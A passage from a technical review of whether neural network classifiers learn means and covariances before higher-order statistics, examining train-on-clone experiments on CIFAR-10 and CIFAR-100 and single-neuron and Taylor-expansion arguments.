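Ravuri and Vinyals also show that a closer match of means and covariances doesn't guarantee better training data. The Fréchet Inception distance, a common score for image generators, compares the means and covariances of the features that a trained network computes from real and generated images. A lower value is better. One set of BigGAN-deep images scored 7.4, while near-identical reconstructions of real photographs scored 8.7. Yet a classifier trained on the BigGAN-deep images reached only 39% accuracy on real photographs,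 and one trained on the reconstructions reached 70%. These are moments of features, not pixels, but the result suggests that matching the first two moments is not enough to validate a generative clone.

The score is still used for diffusion models. *Representation-Conditioned Diffusion Models for Guided Training Data Generation* (2026) describes training a ResNet-50 on real and on generated versions of ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, with the same settings for both.

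### Missing modes, wrong labels and near-copies

A generator can leave out part of a class, a failure known as mode dropping. Ravuri and Vinyals found that a classifier trained on images from BigGAN-deep recognised no real balloons, paddlewheels, pencil sharpeners or spatulas, a failure hidden by its average accuracy. *A Classification-Based Study of Covariate Shift in GAN Distributions* (2017) describes a less obvious version of the fault, in which every image looks good and has a valid label but some kinds of image are too common and others too rare.

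Checking the moments of a clone catches only large omissions. Suppose 5% of the images in a class have a bright background, and a background pixel with a standard deviation of 65 is on average 65 levels brighter in those images than in the rest. If the generator produces none of these images, the pixel's mean falls by about 3 levels out of 255 and its variance by about 5%. Changes this small would barely affect an error averaged over all pixels.

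According to *Diffusion-Based Data Augmentation for Image Recognition* (2026), diffusion models already depict broad categories reasonably well, so differences in classifier accuracy come mainly from the diversity of the samples. *Beyond Real Data* (2025) reports that a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 captured some classes better than others, and that this affected a classifier's accuracy on each class. Both works add generated images to real ones, and the real images can partly make up for what the generator misses, but a clone contains no real images.

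Wrong labels are a problem mainly for CIFAR-5m. If Big-Transfer were as accurate on generated images as on real ones, about 75,000 of the 5 million training labels would be wrong. The true number is probably higher, since some generated images do not clearly belong to any class. Two results from Nakkiran and colleagues are also what one would expect if several percent of CIFAR-5m's labels could not be predicted from the image. Replacing the ResNet18 with the stronger WideResNet cut the error on CIFAR-10 by more than a third, from 5.0% to 3.2%, but the error on CIFAR-5m only from 9.6% to 9.1%. The WideResNet trained on CIFAR-5m also did slightly better on real photographs than on CIFAR-5m.

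Near-copies of training images create the opposite problem, because they make a clone look too good. A copy keeps the statistics of every order, so a clone made largely of copies would track the original without revealing which statistics matter. Ravuri and Vinyals warn that a generator that memorises its training set gets the same classification accuracy score as the original data. Shmelkov and colleagues suggest that a GAN-test accuracy well above the accuracy on real test images is a sign of memorisation, since classifiers do best on images they trained on. The WGAN clone and CIFAR-5m both score below real test images. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but a sizeable minority of the images could still be copies. Measuring the distance from each generated image to its nearest training image would be a more direct check, but Refinetti and colleagues don't report one.

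A network can still easily tell recent diffusion samples from photographs. In *Exploring the Equivalence of Closed-Set Generative and Real Data Augmentation*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a network to distinguish CIFAR-10 images from samples of EDM, a strong diffusion model trained only on CIFAR-10, and it was right more than 98% of the time. But the features that an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier computed for the two sets overlapped substantially. The samples and photographs must therefore differ in some statistics, and the classifier appears to make little use of those statistics. This fits the suggestion by Refinetti and colleagues that only part of each higher-order cumulant affects classification at a given stage.

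Wang and colleagues also estimated how many generated images must be added to a real training set to match the gain from adding a given number of real ones. By their fitted formula, adding 5,000 real images to a starting set of 5,000 CIFAR-10 images helps as much as adding about 6,700 generated ones, and adding 10,000 helps as much as adding about 24,000. The formula is only a rough guide, because for a starting set of 25,000 it implies that generated images help more than real ones, which contradicts their finding that matching a gain from real images always takes more generated ones.

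### What diffusion models learn first

A diffusion clone's errors depend on what its generator learns early and what it learns late or never. *An Analytical Theory of Spectral Bias in the Learning Dynamics* (2025) analyses simple denoising networks and finds that the time they need to reproduce the variance in a principal direction is proportional to λ^(−α), where λ is that variance and α is a positive exponent. With α = 1, a direction with a hundredth of another's variance takes a hundred times as long to learn. In images, high-variance directions correspond to global structure and low-variance ones to fine detail, so these networks learn global structure first. The law held in experiments with deep fully connected networks, but convolutional networks, the usual choice for images, instead learned small patches first.

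Diffusion models learn higher-order statistics even later. In the denoising experiment on greyscale CIFAR-10 images in *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models*, the loss on the Gaussian clone levelled off after about 1,000 steps, while the loss on real images kept falling. The same happened with CelebA.

If generators and classifiers both learn low-order statistics first, a diffusion clone is likely to be least accurate in the statistics that a classifier uses last. This shared bias may partly explain why training on CIFAR-5m tracks training on CIFAR-10 for about 2,000 steps. The Gaussian clone does not have this problem, because a formula determines its content.

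*A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* also derives the order mathematically for the mixed cumulant model, an artificial data source whose covariance and higher-order cumulants can be adjusted separately. Its inputs have d components and are plain Gaussian noise in all but two directions, u and v. Along u, they are Gaussian with a larger variance. Along v, they have the same variance as the noise but are not Gaussian, so v can be detected only from cumulants of order four and above. The denoiser is a single neuron with a weight vector w of length one, and it counts as having learned a direction once w overlaps substantially with that direction.

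At the start, w is random and its overlap a with either direction is about 1/√d. With learning rate η, each training step adds an amount proportional to ηa to the overlap with u, which therefore grows exponentially. The overlap with v grows only by an amount proportional to ηa³, which is tiny when a is small. It therefore takes on the order of d/η steps to become large. Each step uses one new sample, and the noise in single samples means η must be below about 1/d². Learning v therefore takes at least on the order of d³ samples, while learning u takes about d, up to logarithmic factors. For a greyscale CIFAR-10 image, d is 1,024, so d is roughly a thousand and d³ roughly a billion.

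That gap is far larger than in real training, where the denoiser begins to use higher-order statistics after about 1,000 steps. The paper acknowledges that even d² samples would not fully explain such a rapid separation. The mismatch probably arises because the model isolates the higher-order structure completely, while natural images do not. When the strengths of the signals along u and v are positively correlated across samples, and the initial overlaps with u and v have the same sign, learning u helps the neuron learn v. It then learns both directions from a number of samples roughly proportional to d.

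## Training on clones and testing on the original: the image experiments

In the train-on-clone test, a network trains on a clone and then classifies real images. Refinetti and colleagues ran this test on CIFAR-10 with five architectures, and on CIFAR-100 with only the Gaussian clone.

### The protocol

Refinetti and colleagues trained each network three times on each dataset. All runs of an architecture start from the same random weights, the defaults in the PyTorch software library, and differ only in the order of the images and the random augmentation. The shared start matters because two random starts can give different accuracies after 50 steps even on the same data. But the band around each curve, which shows the spread between the three runs, therefore leaves out any variation due to the starting weights. A different start might move the points of divergence by more than the bands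 suggest.

The training settings are a learning rate of 0.005, momentum of 0.9, weight decay of 0.0005, batches of 128 images and 200 epochs, or passes through the training set. With momentum, each step follows a running sum of past gradients instead of the latest one alone:

v ← 0.9v + g, then w ← w − 0.005v,

where w is a weight and g is the gradient of the batch's loss with respect to it. If g stays constant, v grows to 10g, so the steps become ten times as long as they would be without momentum. Weight decay adds 0.0005w to g, which pulls every weight slowly towards zero. Over the first 50 steps this shrinks a weight by only about 0.1%.

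The learning rate falls along half a cosine wave and reaches nearly zero at the end. At step t out of T it is

0.0025 × (1 + cos(πt/T)).

At step 2,000 of about 78,000 it is still at 99.8% of its initial value, so it is practically constant while the ResNet18 curves separate.

The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, so an accuracy near 40% has a standard error of about half a percentage point. Part of this error cancels in a comparison of two networks tested on the same images. Refinetti and colleagues give the points where the curves diverge as round numbers and state no rule for when two curves count as separate, so these points are best treated as approximate readings from a plot.

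### What augmentation does to the statistics

Because random crops and flips are linear, they keep means and covariances matched, as a short calculation confirms. Let the matrices T₁ to T₁₆₂ carry out the 81 possible crops in two orientations, with black padding, and let a class have mean μ and covariance C before augmentation. Afterwards it has

mean = average of Tₖμ,
second moment = average of Tₖ(C + μμᵀ)Tₖᵀ,

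with both averages taken over all 162 values of k. Only μ and C appear on the right, so no other property of the images affects the result.

The augmented clone differs most visibly from one Gaussian per class at the edges of the image. The top-left pixel of an augmented image comes from the picture in 25 of the 81 crops and from the black padding in the other 56. If that pixel has mean 120 and standard deviation 65 when it comes from the picture, its skewness over all 81 crops (the third cumulant divided by the variance to the power 3/2) is about 1.6, compared with 0 for a Gaussian. Padding never reaches the central 24 × 24 pixels, so only shifting and mirroring contribute to the difference there.

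All the extra structure in the clone follows from μ, C and the cropping rule, so it adds no information about the class. But even while the curves agree, the network may respond to higher-order structure that cropping adds to both datasets.

### ResNet18 on CIFAR-10

The main result concerns ResNet18, the only architecture for which Refinetti and colleagues give the points of divergence in numbers. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so an epoch takes 391 steps and the whole run 78,200. The steps then convert as follows:

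| Clone | Steps before its curve leaves the baseline | Images processed | Epochs | Share of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-covariance Gaussian | about 50 | 6,400 | 0.13 | 0.06% |
| WGAN | about 1,000 | 128,000 | 2.6 | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-5m | about 2,000 | 256,000 | 5.1 | 2.6% |

The curves separate in the order that the distributional simplicity bias predicts, with the Gaussian clone first. But the agreement with the Gaussian clone ends after only an eighth of the first epoch, when the network has trained on about 640 images per class. 640 images vary in at most 639 independent directions, and a colour image has 3,072 dimensions, so the network can't have used the whole covariance matrix by then. At most it has used the directions of largest variance or those that best separate the classes.

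Between steps 50 and 1,000, the baseline network gains accuracy from something that both generative clones contain and the Gaussian clone lacks. Higher-order cumulants are the obvious candidate, though the Gaussian clone may also be missing the covariances between colours. The later gap between the WGAN clone and CIFAR-5m is harder to interpret because neither clone matches the cumulants only up to a definite order. Their points of divergence show that CIFAR-5m is a better substitute for the photographs, but not which cumulants make it better.

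Refinetti and colleagues also write that the networks trained on CIFAR-5m and on CIFAR-10 agree "for almost the entire training". This is hard to reconcile with a divergence after 2,000 steps, when more than 97% of the run remains. They may have been thinking of a logarithmic time axis, on which step 2,000 lies about two thirds of the way from step 1 to the end. Or they may have meant that the gap stays small for a long time after it opens. The gap does not stay negligible, because Nakkiran and colleagues found a 6-percentage-point difference between their fully trained ResNet18s.

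Refinetti and colleagues use the remark to argue that a low-degree approximation in the weights cannot explain the whole sequence in deep networks. With the figure of 2,000 steps, the argument works only if that approximation fails well before then. That is plausible for a ResNet18, but they did not measure it.

### Other architectures

The other four networks differ mainly in how they treat neighbouring pixels. The simplest, a fully connected two-layer network with 512 hidden neurons, takes greyscale images. Every hidden neuron has a separate weight for every pixel, so the architecture contains no information about which pixels are neighbours. The network would learn equally well if the pixels of all images were shuffled in the same way. LeNet, a small network from the 1990s, has five layers, two of which are convolutional, meaning they apply the same small filters at every position in the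 image. DenseNet121 is a much deeper convolutional network, with connections that skip layers. The vision transformer cuts the image into patches, treats them as a sequence and computes how strongly each patch should influence the others, instead of sliding convolutional filters over neighbouring pixels.

Refinetti and colleagues adapted ResNet18 and DenseNet121 to small images. The standard versions, designed for ImageNet, shrink a CIFAR-10 image from 32 × 32 to 8 × 8 positions in their first layers. The adapted versions use first-layer filters 3 pixels wide instead of 7, move them one pixel at a time, and omit the first pooling layer, which would shrink the image.

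All five networks learned distributions of increasing complexity. Training on a simpler clone matched training on the original images for less time than training on a more realistic clone did. The vision transformer is the most informative addition because it shows that the pattern doesn't depend on convolutions, which might favour the local correlations that a covariance matrix describes.

The number of steps before the curves diverge can't be compared across all five networks, because the two-layer network trains with batches of 64 and no momentum. Fifty of its steps cover 3,200 images instead of 6,400, and for the same steady gradient each step is a tenth as long. If its curves stayed together for more steps than those of ResNet18, slower training alone could explain it.

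The two-layer network was also the only one to reverse the ranking of the clones. In the long run, it classified real images better after training on the Gaussian clone than on the WGAN clone. Refinetti and colleagues suggest that precise means and covariances matter more to such a simple network than the higher-order cumulants generated by the WGAN's convolutions. LeNet already does better with the WGAN clone, which fits their explanation because LeNet's filters can detect local patterns such as edges anywhere in an image.

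Two other explanations are possible. The WGAN images may be less varied than the photographs, which would hurt any network but might matter less to one that gains a lot from realistic local detail. Alternatively, the Gaussian clone may help the two-layer network because its greyscale images have too little noise around the class means, rather than because their second moments are precise. If the clone lacks the covariances between colours, its greyscale images have this reduced noise and their second moments are inaccurate.

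One could narrow down the cause of the WGAN clone's low accuracy by training the two-layer network on a further clone, sampled from Gaussians fitted to the WGAN images of each class. If accuracy on real images stayed as low as with the WGAN clone, the likely cause would be errors in the WGAN's means and covariances. If accuracy rose to the level of the ordinary Gaussian clone, the cause would be the WGAN's higher-order structure.

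### Starting from pretrained weights

Random initial weights might produce the bias by themselves. A neuron in a fully connected first layer adds up many pixel values, each multiplied by an independent random weight. By the central limit theorem, such sums tend to look Gaussian across images even when the images are not, and a Gaussian distribution is fully determined by its mean and variance. The network might therefore start out insensitive to higher-order statistics, regardless of any bias from the training procedure.

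Refinetti and colleagues tested this with a ResNet18 pretrained on ImageNet. Its weights were large and strongly correlated, so the argument from independent random weights no longer applied. They then trained all its layers on CIFAR-10 and on each clone with the same protocol as before. Pretraining made learning much faster and raised the final accuracy, but the network trained on CIFAR-10 still overtook the clone-trained networks in accuracy in the same order.

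Pretraining raised the final accuracy of the unmodified ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 from 85% to 88%. The randomly initialised ResNet18 in the main experiment reached roughly 92%, but it isn't a fair comparison because its first layer had been changed to shrink images less. The pretrained network had to keep the original first layer because its weights belonged to that architecture.

This control is good evidence that the central limit theorem is not the sole cause. Some weights are still random, because a network with 1,000 ImageNet outputs normally needs a new last layer for ten classes. But that layer receives features learned from photographs, and many of them respond to edges and textures, which a Gaussian distribution can't reproduce faithfully, so one might have expected the pretrained network to benefit from real photographs at once.

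So it is unclear what the network carried over from ImageNet. Refinetti and colleagues note that several earlier papers attribute part of the benefit of pretraining to good initial weights rather than transferred concepts. Going through the same stages faster would be consistent with that explanation.

### Two Gaussians or ten

A Gaussian clone normally has one Gaussian per class, but what counts as a class depends on the task. For example, cats, dogs and horses could be separate classes or could all belong to the class "animal". When a network trained on the original images starts to outperform one trained on a clone with one Gaussian per class, it may have begun to use higher-order cumulants within each kind of object, or it may only be using the fact that a class contains several kinds.

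To tell these apart, Refinetti and colleagues turned CIFAR-10 into a task with two classes. Cats, deer, dogs, frogs and horses formed one class, and aeroplanes, cars, birds, ships and trucks the other. CIFAR-10 has six animal categories and four vehicle categories, so to split them evenly they grouped birds, which share their blue backgrounds with ships, with the vehicles. They then made two clones of this task. One had a single Gaussian for each class, and the other had one for each of the ten original categories, with the same two labels.

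The ten-Gaussian clone keeps more of the original's statistics than the other clone. Each of its classes combines five Gaussians with different means and covariances, so the class as a whole has higher-order cumulants. If LeNet had used these next, training on the ten-Gaussian clone should have matched the baseline for longer. Instead, both clones gave the same test accuracy as the original for the same number of steps, and the ten-Gaussian clone gave better results than the other only later. Refinetti and colleagues conclude that when the clones stopped matching the original, LeNet began using higher-order cumulants and not a finer mixture. But the finer mixture has higher-order cumulants too, so it is more exact to say that LeNet began using structure within the ten original categories.

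A less interesting possibility is that the two clones barely differ in anything a network could detect so early. If two equally common categories have a standard deviation of 65 in some pixel and means 20 levels apart, their mixture has an excess kurtosis of only about −0.001 in that pixel. This objection is not decisive, because combining many pixels would make the difference larger, as would differences between the covariances. Measuring how well a network can tell the two clones apart would settle the question.

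Loureiro, Sicuro and colleagues had made a similar comparison with logistic regression, a linear classifier, in *Learning Gaussian Mixtures with Generalised Linear Models* (2021). They separated the MNIST digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, and approximated the images by two Gaussians or by ten. Both approximations reproduced the general shape of the real error curve, but the ten-Gaussian one was closer. This agrees with the late part of the LeNet result. It can't confirm or contradict the early part, because the curves show the error of a fully fitted classifier against the number of training examples, not training steps.

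Loureiro and colleagues applied both approximations only to MNIST. For Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, they used two Gaussians, one for clothes and one for accessories. Refinetti and colleagues incorrectly report that the comparison was made on both datasets.

An artificial example from the paper shows when the number of Gaussians matters. Four equally noisy clusters are centered at the corners of a square, at (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). If the two right clusters form one class and the two left clusters form the other, the best boundary is the vertical line between them. Replacing the two clusters in each class with one Gaussian stretches the class parallel to this boundary, and the error of logistic regression stays the same within the error bars.

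If diagonally opposite corners share a label instead, both classes have their mean at the centre of the square. The single Gaussian for each class is then an elongated cloud, densest at the centre, where the real class has a gap. In this case the learning curves of the two versions differed significantly. So the two-Gaussian clone fails when the boundary depends on how the clusters are arranged within a class. The CIFAR-10 result suggests that this arrangement matters to LeNet only late in training.

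### CIFAR-100

The CIFAR-100 result supports the bias least. Refinetti and colleagues trained the same architectures on the original and on a clone with 100 Gaussians, again three times each. They enlarged the two simplest networks, giving the two-layer network 2,048 hidden neurons and LeNet's last hidden layer 120 neurons instead of 84. These two networks matched the baseline at the beginning of training, but in the deeper ones the discrepancy appeared "very early during training".

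Refinetti and colleagues leave it to future work to test the conjecture on CIFAR-100 with more accurate clones. WGAN or diffusion clones would show whether the later stages also occur on this dataset. They would not explain the early divergence from the Gaussian clone, because a Gaussian clone with the right means and covariances is as accurate as a Gaussian clone can be. It is unclear whether the Gaussian clone used here had flaws that mattered or whether deep networks need higher-order statistics almost from the start.

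The second answer would not contradict the conjecture, which sets no minimum length for any stage. CIFAR-100 has much finer classes than CIFAR-10, including several kinds of tree and several kinds of flower. Average images and covariances probably separate such classes poorly, so a network might soon gain more from other cues. The deeper networks may also pass through the early stage in fewer steps. A larger number of examples per class can't be the reason, because after 50 steps a network has trained on only about 64 images of each CIFAR-100 class, a tenth as many as for CIFAR-10.

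If a flaw in the clone is responsible, it is more likely to be missing covariances between colours than singular covariance matrices, a limit the original images share. Missing colour covariances would leave the greyscale two-layer network with roughly the right pattern of correlations, if not the right noise level, and would mislead a network that relies on colour contrasts. But the same flaw would have affected CIFAR-10, where ResNet18 still agreed with the baseline for about 50 steps.

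Batch normalisation, which ResNet18 and DenseNet121 use to rescale the activity of their hidden layers, could also contribute. During training, it subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation of the current batch, but at test time it uses running averages collected during training. A network trained on a clone therefore classifies real photographs using averages from clone images. In the first layer, these averages depend only on the means and covariances of the images. After the first non-linearity, they also depend on higher-order statistics, so the activity may be wrongly scaled and the accuracy too low even if the weights are as good as the baseline's.

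An experimenter could check this with little computation by recomputing the averages on real training images before each test, a step that Refinetti and colleagues do not mention. The same check would apply to the CIFAR-10 curves. The vision transformer normally rescales each image separately and keeps no running averages, so if it diverges just as early, batch normalisation can't be the main cause.

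### Later work and larger datasets

The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* states as a general fact that networks trained with SGD learn low-order statistics first, citing Refinetti and colleagues. For image classifiers, the train-on-clone evidence for this claim comes entirely from 32 × 32 pixel images. The best-known later experiments, by Belrose and colleagues and in *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models*, don't extend that evidence directly because they train on the original dataset and test on clones. The diffusion paper averages its curves over three random initialisations, a check that Refinetti and colleagues couldn't make in their 2023 experiment because their networks started from the same weights.

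*The Breakdown of Gaussian Universality in Classification of High-dimensional Linear Factor Mixtures* (2024) is closer in design. It trains linear classifiers on 512 Fashion-MNIST images or on 512 samples from a matching Gaussian mixture, and tests both on real Fashion-MNIST images. But it varies the strength of the penalty on large weights, not the training time, so its curves have no point of divergence in the sense used here.

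None of these studies runs the train-on-clone test on ImageNet. Refinetti and colleagues did not try it because it would have needed 1,000 generative models, but the Gaussian clone does not require them. Its covariance matrices would be enormous at 224 × 224 pixels, but the blending recipe avoids computing them by taking a randomly weighted sum of the images in a class.

An ImageNet class has at most 1,300 training images with about 150,000 numbers each, so one clone image takes around 200 million multiplications. A clone of all 1.28 million images takes about 2.5 × 10¹⁴, which a modern GPU can do in minutes, plus the time to read and write the files. Training the classifiers would take far more compute than making the clone, but for the first stage, a few hundred steps would be enough to find the point of divergence if the curves separate as early as they do on CIFAR.

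The stages after the Gaussian one do need a generator, and one that makes better-looking images may not make a better clone. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) examines why images from modern text-to-image models are unreliable training data for classifiers. It hypothesizes that these models trade variety for realism in individual images, and tests this by comparing Shmelkov and colleagues' GAN-train and GAN-test accuracy. If GAN-test accuracy, the score on generated images of a classifier trained on real ones, is much higher than GAN-train accuracy, the generated classes are probably too easy to separate and lack the difficult cases near the boundaries between real classes. A network trained on such a clone would diverge from the baseline early because of these missing cases, whatever order of statistics it was using by then.

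Refinetti and colleagues suggest extending the hierarchy another way, by matching correlations between image patches or features instead of pixels. For the deep networks, this might reveal more than a better generator would, since their layers combine pixels into patches and features anyway.

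## Why means and covariances should be learned first

Refinetti and colleagues derive mathematically the order in which a single neuron learns the statistics of a simple artificial dataset, before they turn to images. For deep networks, there is no such derivation. The expectation rests instead on a looser argument about the loss and on theory about how many examples it takes to find structure that the covariance doesn't capture.

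### One neuron and two rectangles

Each example has D components and a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first two components, x₁ and x₂, are uniformly distributed inside one of two rectangles, one for each class. The rectangles have the same shape and lie opposite each other about the origin. A line parallel to the x₁ axis separates them perfectly, and Refinetti and colleagues call this boundary the oracle. The other components are standard Gaussian noise, independent of the label.

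The neuron computes λ = w·x, where w is its weight vector, and outputs σ(λ). (The paper also divides λ by √D, which only rescales the weights.) The function σ is S-shaped, and tanh will do as an example. Training lowers the average of (σ(λ) − y)². If the steps are very small and each uses the average over all the data, SGD becomes a smooth motion called gradient flow:

dw/dt = −η E[(σ(λ) − y) σ′(λ) x],

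where η is the learning rate, with a factor of 2 absorbed into it.

Refinetti and colleagues print this equation without the minus sign. Without it, training increases the neuron's loss, and the weights first grow in the direction that gets the labels wrong. The steady states are the same with either sign, so the error doesn't affect the classifiers derived from them.

Near λ = 0, tanh λ is λ − λ³/3 and its derivative is 1 − λ², up to higher powers. Inserting both and setting η = 1 gives

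dw/dt = E[yx] − E[λx] − E[yλ²x] + (4/3)E[λ³x] + …

The four terms contain zero, one, two and three factors of w. While the weights are small, the early terms dominate.

### What each order adds

At zeroth order only E[yx] remains. It equals m/2, where m is the mean of the positive class minus the mean of the negative class. The weights grow steadily in the direction of m, and the resulting classifier depends on the classes only through their means.

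The first-order term is E[λx] = Cw, where C is the matrix of second moments over both classes together. It is not obvious how a matrix that ignores the labels can help to tell the classes apart. But C splits into two parts,

C = Σ + mmᵀ/4,

where Σ is the covariance within a class, which is the same for both rectangles. The flow stops when Cw = m/2, or

Σw = (1/2 − m·w/4) m.

The bracket is a number, so w points along Σ⁻¹m. This is Fisher's linear discriminant, which gives less weight to a difference in means in directions where the classes are widely spread.

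Suppose m = (2, 1) and Σ has variances 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. To get accuracies from a simple formula, let both classes be Gaussian. A classifier with weights w then has accuracy

Φ(w·m / (2√(wᵀΣw))),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For w = m this is Φ(5/(2√17)) = Φ(0.606), or 72.8%. The discriminant Σ⁻¹m = (0.5, 1) gives Φ(0.707), or 76.0%. It puts most of its weight on the second component, although the class means differ more in the first.

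The first-order flow has an exact solution, so we can follow the change over time. Starting from w = 0, the weights first grow in the ratio 2:1 and end at (1/6, 1/3), a ratio of 1:2. At time 0.5/η, they are about equal and the accuracy is 74.7%. The two eigenvalues of C, 5.07 and 1.18, set the speed of learning in each direction, so the direction with the larger second moment settles first. In photographs, the corresponding eigenvalues differ by orders of magnitude, so a neuron trained on them would learn the covariance gradually, starting with the directions of largest variance.

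The second-order term, E[yλ²x], averages products of three input components. A rectangle is symmetric about its centre, so its third cumulants are zero and the term reduces to a combination of m and Σw. Both vectors are already in the equation, so the steady state still points along Σ⁻¹m. Batterman and Woodward, who retell the expansion, say that the second order makes no contribution. That depends on the symmetry, because skewed classes have nonzero third cumulants, which would enter at this order.

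Non-Gaussian structure first appears at third order, where E[λ³x] averages products of four components. Part of this average follows from means and covariances and again yields only m and Σw. The rest comes from the fourth cumulant within a class, and the steady state becomes

c₁m = c₂Σw + c₃K(w),

where c₁, c₂ and c₃ are numbers that depend on w, and component i of K(w) is the sum of κ₄(xᵢ, xⱼ, xₖ, xₗ)wⱼwₖwₗ over all j, k and l. Refinetti and colleagues treat c₃ as small and find a correction to the discriminant that is proportional to −Σ⁻¹K, with K evaluated at the discriminant's weights.

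If a rectangle extends a distance aᵢ on either side of its centre along axis i, its variance along that axis is aᵢ²/3 and its fourth cumulant is −2aᵢ⁴/15. The correction then enlarges the discriminant's weight on component i by a fraction proportional to (mᵢ/aᵢ)². The rectangles overlap along x₁ but not along x₂, so this fraction is larger for x₂ and the boundary turns towards the oracle.

Suppose the two classes occupy rectangles centred at (1, 0.5) and (−1, −0.5), each extending 3 units either way along x₁ and 0.45 along x₂. The mean-difference classifier is right 70.8% of the time and the discriminant 99.7%. The correction increases the weight on x₂ proportionally 11 times as much as the weight on x₁, which tilts the line in the direction needed to remove the remaining errors.

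The derivation doesn't determine the sign of c₃, though. For tanh, c₃ = −4/3, and while the weights are small, this negative sign turns the boundary away from the oracle. The simulated neuron still reaches the oracle, so powers beyond the third must reverse the effect. This is probably because the factor (σ(λ) − y)σ′(λ) almost vanishes for examples far on the correct side of the boundary once their outputs are close to ±1. The weight updates then depend mostly on examples near the boundary, whose positions depend on the exact shape of the rectangles. Also, λ is not small in the simulations, where its typical size is about 1 from the first step. The expansion is therefore a good guide to which statistics enter at which order, but not to the size or sign of their effects.

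Refinetti and colleagues also check which fourth-order quantity matters. If they replace the within-class cumulant with the fourth moment, the correction points roughly opposite to the discriminant. If they use the fourth cumulant of the two classes pooled, they recover only the discriminant.

### The same neuron on clones of the rectangles

If the classes are Gaussian with a common covariance, there is no need to expand anything. For a Gaussian vector ξ with mean zero and covariance Σ, and any smooth function g, a result called Stein's lemma states that

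E[g(w·ξ) ξ] = E[g′(w·ξ)] Σw.

The flow then contains only m and Σw, however large the weights are. A neuron trained on a full-covariance Gaussian clone should therefore end at Fisher's discriminant. On an isotropic clone, Σ is a multiple of the identity matrix, so the discriminant points along m.

Refinetti and colleagues trained one neuron on the rectangles and one on each clone, drawing a new example at every step, and tested all three on the rectangles. At first the three had the same accuracy. The neuron trained on the isotropic clone then levelled off at the accuracy of the mean-difference classifier, while the other two still had equal accuracy. Later, the neuron trained on the full-covariance clone levelled off at the accuracy of the discriminant, and the one trained on the rectangles reached zero error. So Gaussian universality holds for this neuron only early in training.

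Limiting the number of examples has a similar effect to limiting the number of training steps. Refinetti and colleagues also trained the neuron on fixed sets of n examples and recorded its test accuracy at the best stopping point. When n was small, training on the rectangles and training on the full-covariance clone gave the same accuracy. With more examples, training on the rectangles gave higher accuracy. The error fell roughly as a power of n, and the exponent changed at about the value of n where the two accuracies began to differ.

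They offer no theory for this version, but sampling error makes the result plausible. A few examples are enough to roughly estimate the class means. Inverting an estimated covariance matrix requires more than D examples, and estimates of fourth cumulants are even noisier. A network trained on a small dataset might therefore never leave the Gaussian stage, however long it trains.

### Expanding the loss in moments

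Belrose and colleagues argue for the same order from a different expansion, in the input and not in the weights. Let L(x) be the loss of a network on input x. If x has a single component with mean μ, then

E[L(x)] = L(μ) + L″(μ) E[(x − μ)²]/2 + L‴(μ) E[(x − μ)³]/6 + …

With many components, the sum runs over all products of components, and each central moment is multiplied by the matching mixed derivative of L. There is no first-order term because the average deviation from the mean is zero. The mean still affects the expansion because the derivatives are evaluated there. Showing the differences between classes requires a separate expansion for each class or an expansion of all classes around a common point.

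If the inputs lie between 0 and 1, products of more components tend to be smaller, but there are also more of them. Belrose and colleagues expect these two effects to roughly cancel when the components are independent. The factor 1/n! in front of the terms of order n should then make the high orders negligible at the start of training. As the network learns, its derivatives become correlated with the moments of the data and the higher terms grow. Belrose and colleagues suppose that these terms grow in order, the second before the third. They add in a footnote that the low-order terms account for most of the loss at first, so gradient descent can reduce the loss most through them.

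Belrose and colleagues present this as intuition, not proof, and each of its assumptions has weaknesses. First, the loss must be smooth enough to equal its Taylor series. Many networks use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and has a kink there. Its Taylor series around any positive point is just x, which doesn't capture the kink. Belrose and colleagues reply that smooth functions can come arbitrarily close to ReLU, but closer approximations bend more sharply near zero. For example, log(1 + exp(bx))/b approaches ReLU as b grows, but its second and fourth derivatives at zero, b/4 and −b³/8, grow in magnitude. Its Taylor series around zero converges only for |x| below π/b, a range that shrinks as the approximation improves.

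Smooth activation functions have a milder version of the problem. The series for tanh around zero converges only up to |λ| = π/2. When a series has a finite range R, its nth derivative grows roughly like n!/Rⁿ. This cancels the 1/n!, so the terms scale like (|x − μ|/R)ⁿ and shrink only if |x − μ| < R. This geometric decay may be enough for the low orders to dominate early on, but it is much slower than the factorial decay the argument relies on.

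Pixels are not independent either. If all d pixels of an image were always equal, every product of n of them would have the same average, so the moments would not offset the growing number of products as n increases. Only cancellation between derivatives of opposite sign could then keep the high-order terms small. A network with random initial weights probably has such cancellation, but the argument does not prove it.

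The weakest assumption is that the terms grow in order. Two classes might have equal means and nearly equal covariances but be strongly skewed in opposite directions. Learning the third-order term would then reduce the loss far more than learning the second-order term, and the expansion does not require the second-order term to grow first. The assumption may well hold for natural images, but that would be due to the statistics of those images.

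The Taylor expansion also uses moments, whereas the clones separate cumulants. A Gaussian has a fourth central moment of 3σ⁴, so a large fourth-order term in the loss also affects a network trained on a Gaussian clone. If the fourth cumulants contribute little, networks trained on the clone and on the original data can keep agreeing after the fourth-order term becomes important. The step at which they diverge therefore does not mark when the Taylor series needs a third or fourth term.

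### The gap between one neuron and a deep network

Refinetti and colleagues say that their gradient-flow analysis does not readily extend even to two-layer networks. In a single neuron, terms with more factors of the weights w also have more factors of the input, so low-order statistics dominate when the weights are small. This relationship no longer holds with a second layer. A two-layer network without non-linearities outputs a·(Wx), which is second order in the weights but only first order in the input. With twenty such layers, the output is of order twenty in the weights and still first order in the input.

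ReLU networks without constant offsets don't even have a small-weight stage at the start of training. Doubling the input exactly doubles the output, however small the weights are, so the kinks remain and the network never approaches a polynomial. Batch normalisation also removes this stage, because it cancels the overall scale of the weights in the layer before it.

The Taylor expansion of the loss applies to any smooth network, whatever its depth, but it describes one network at one moment and doesn't describe how the weights change. The order in which the network learns the statistics therefore comes entirely from the assumption about growth. The other argument does describe how the weights change, but only for a single neuron.

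### How many examples a non-Gaussian direction costs

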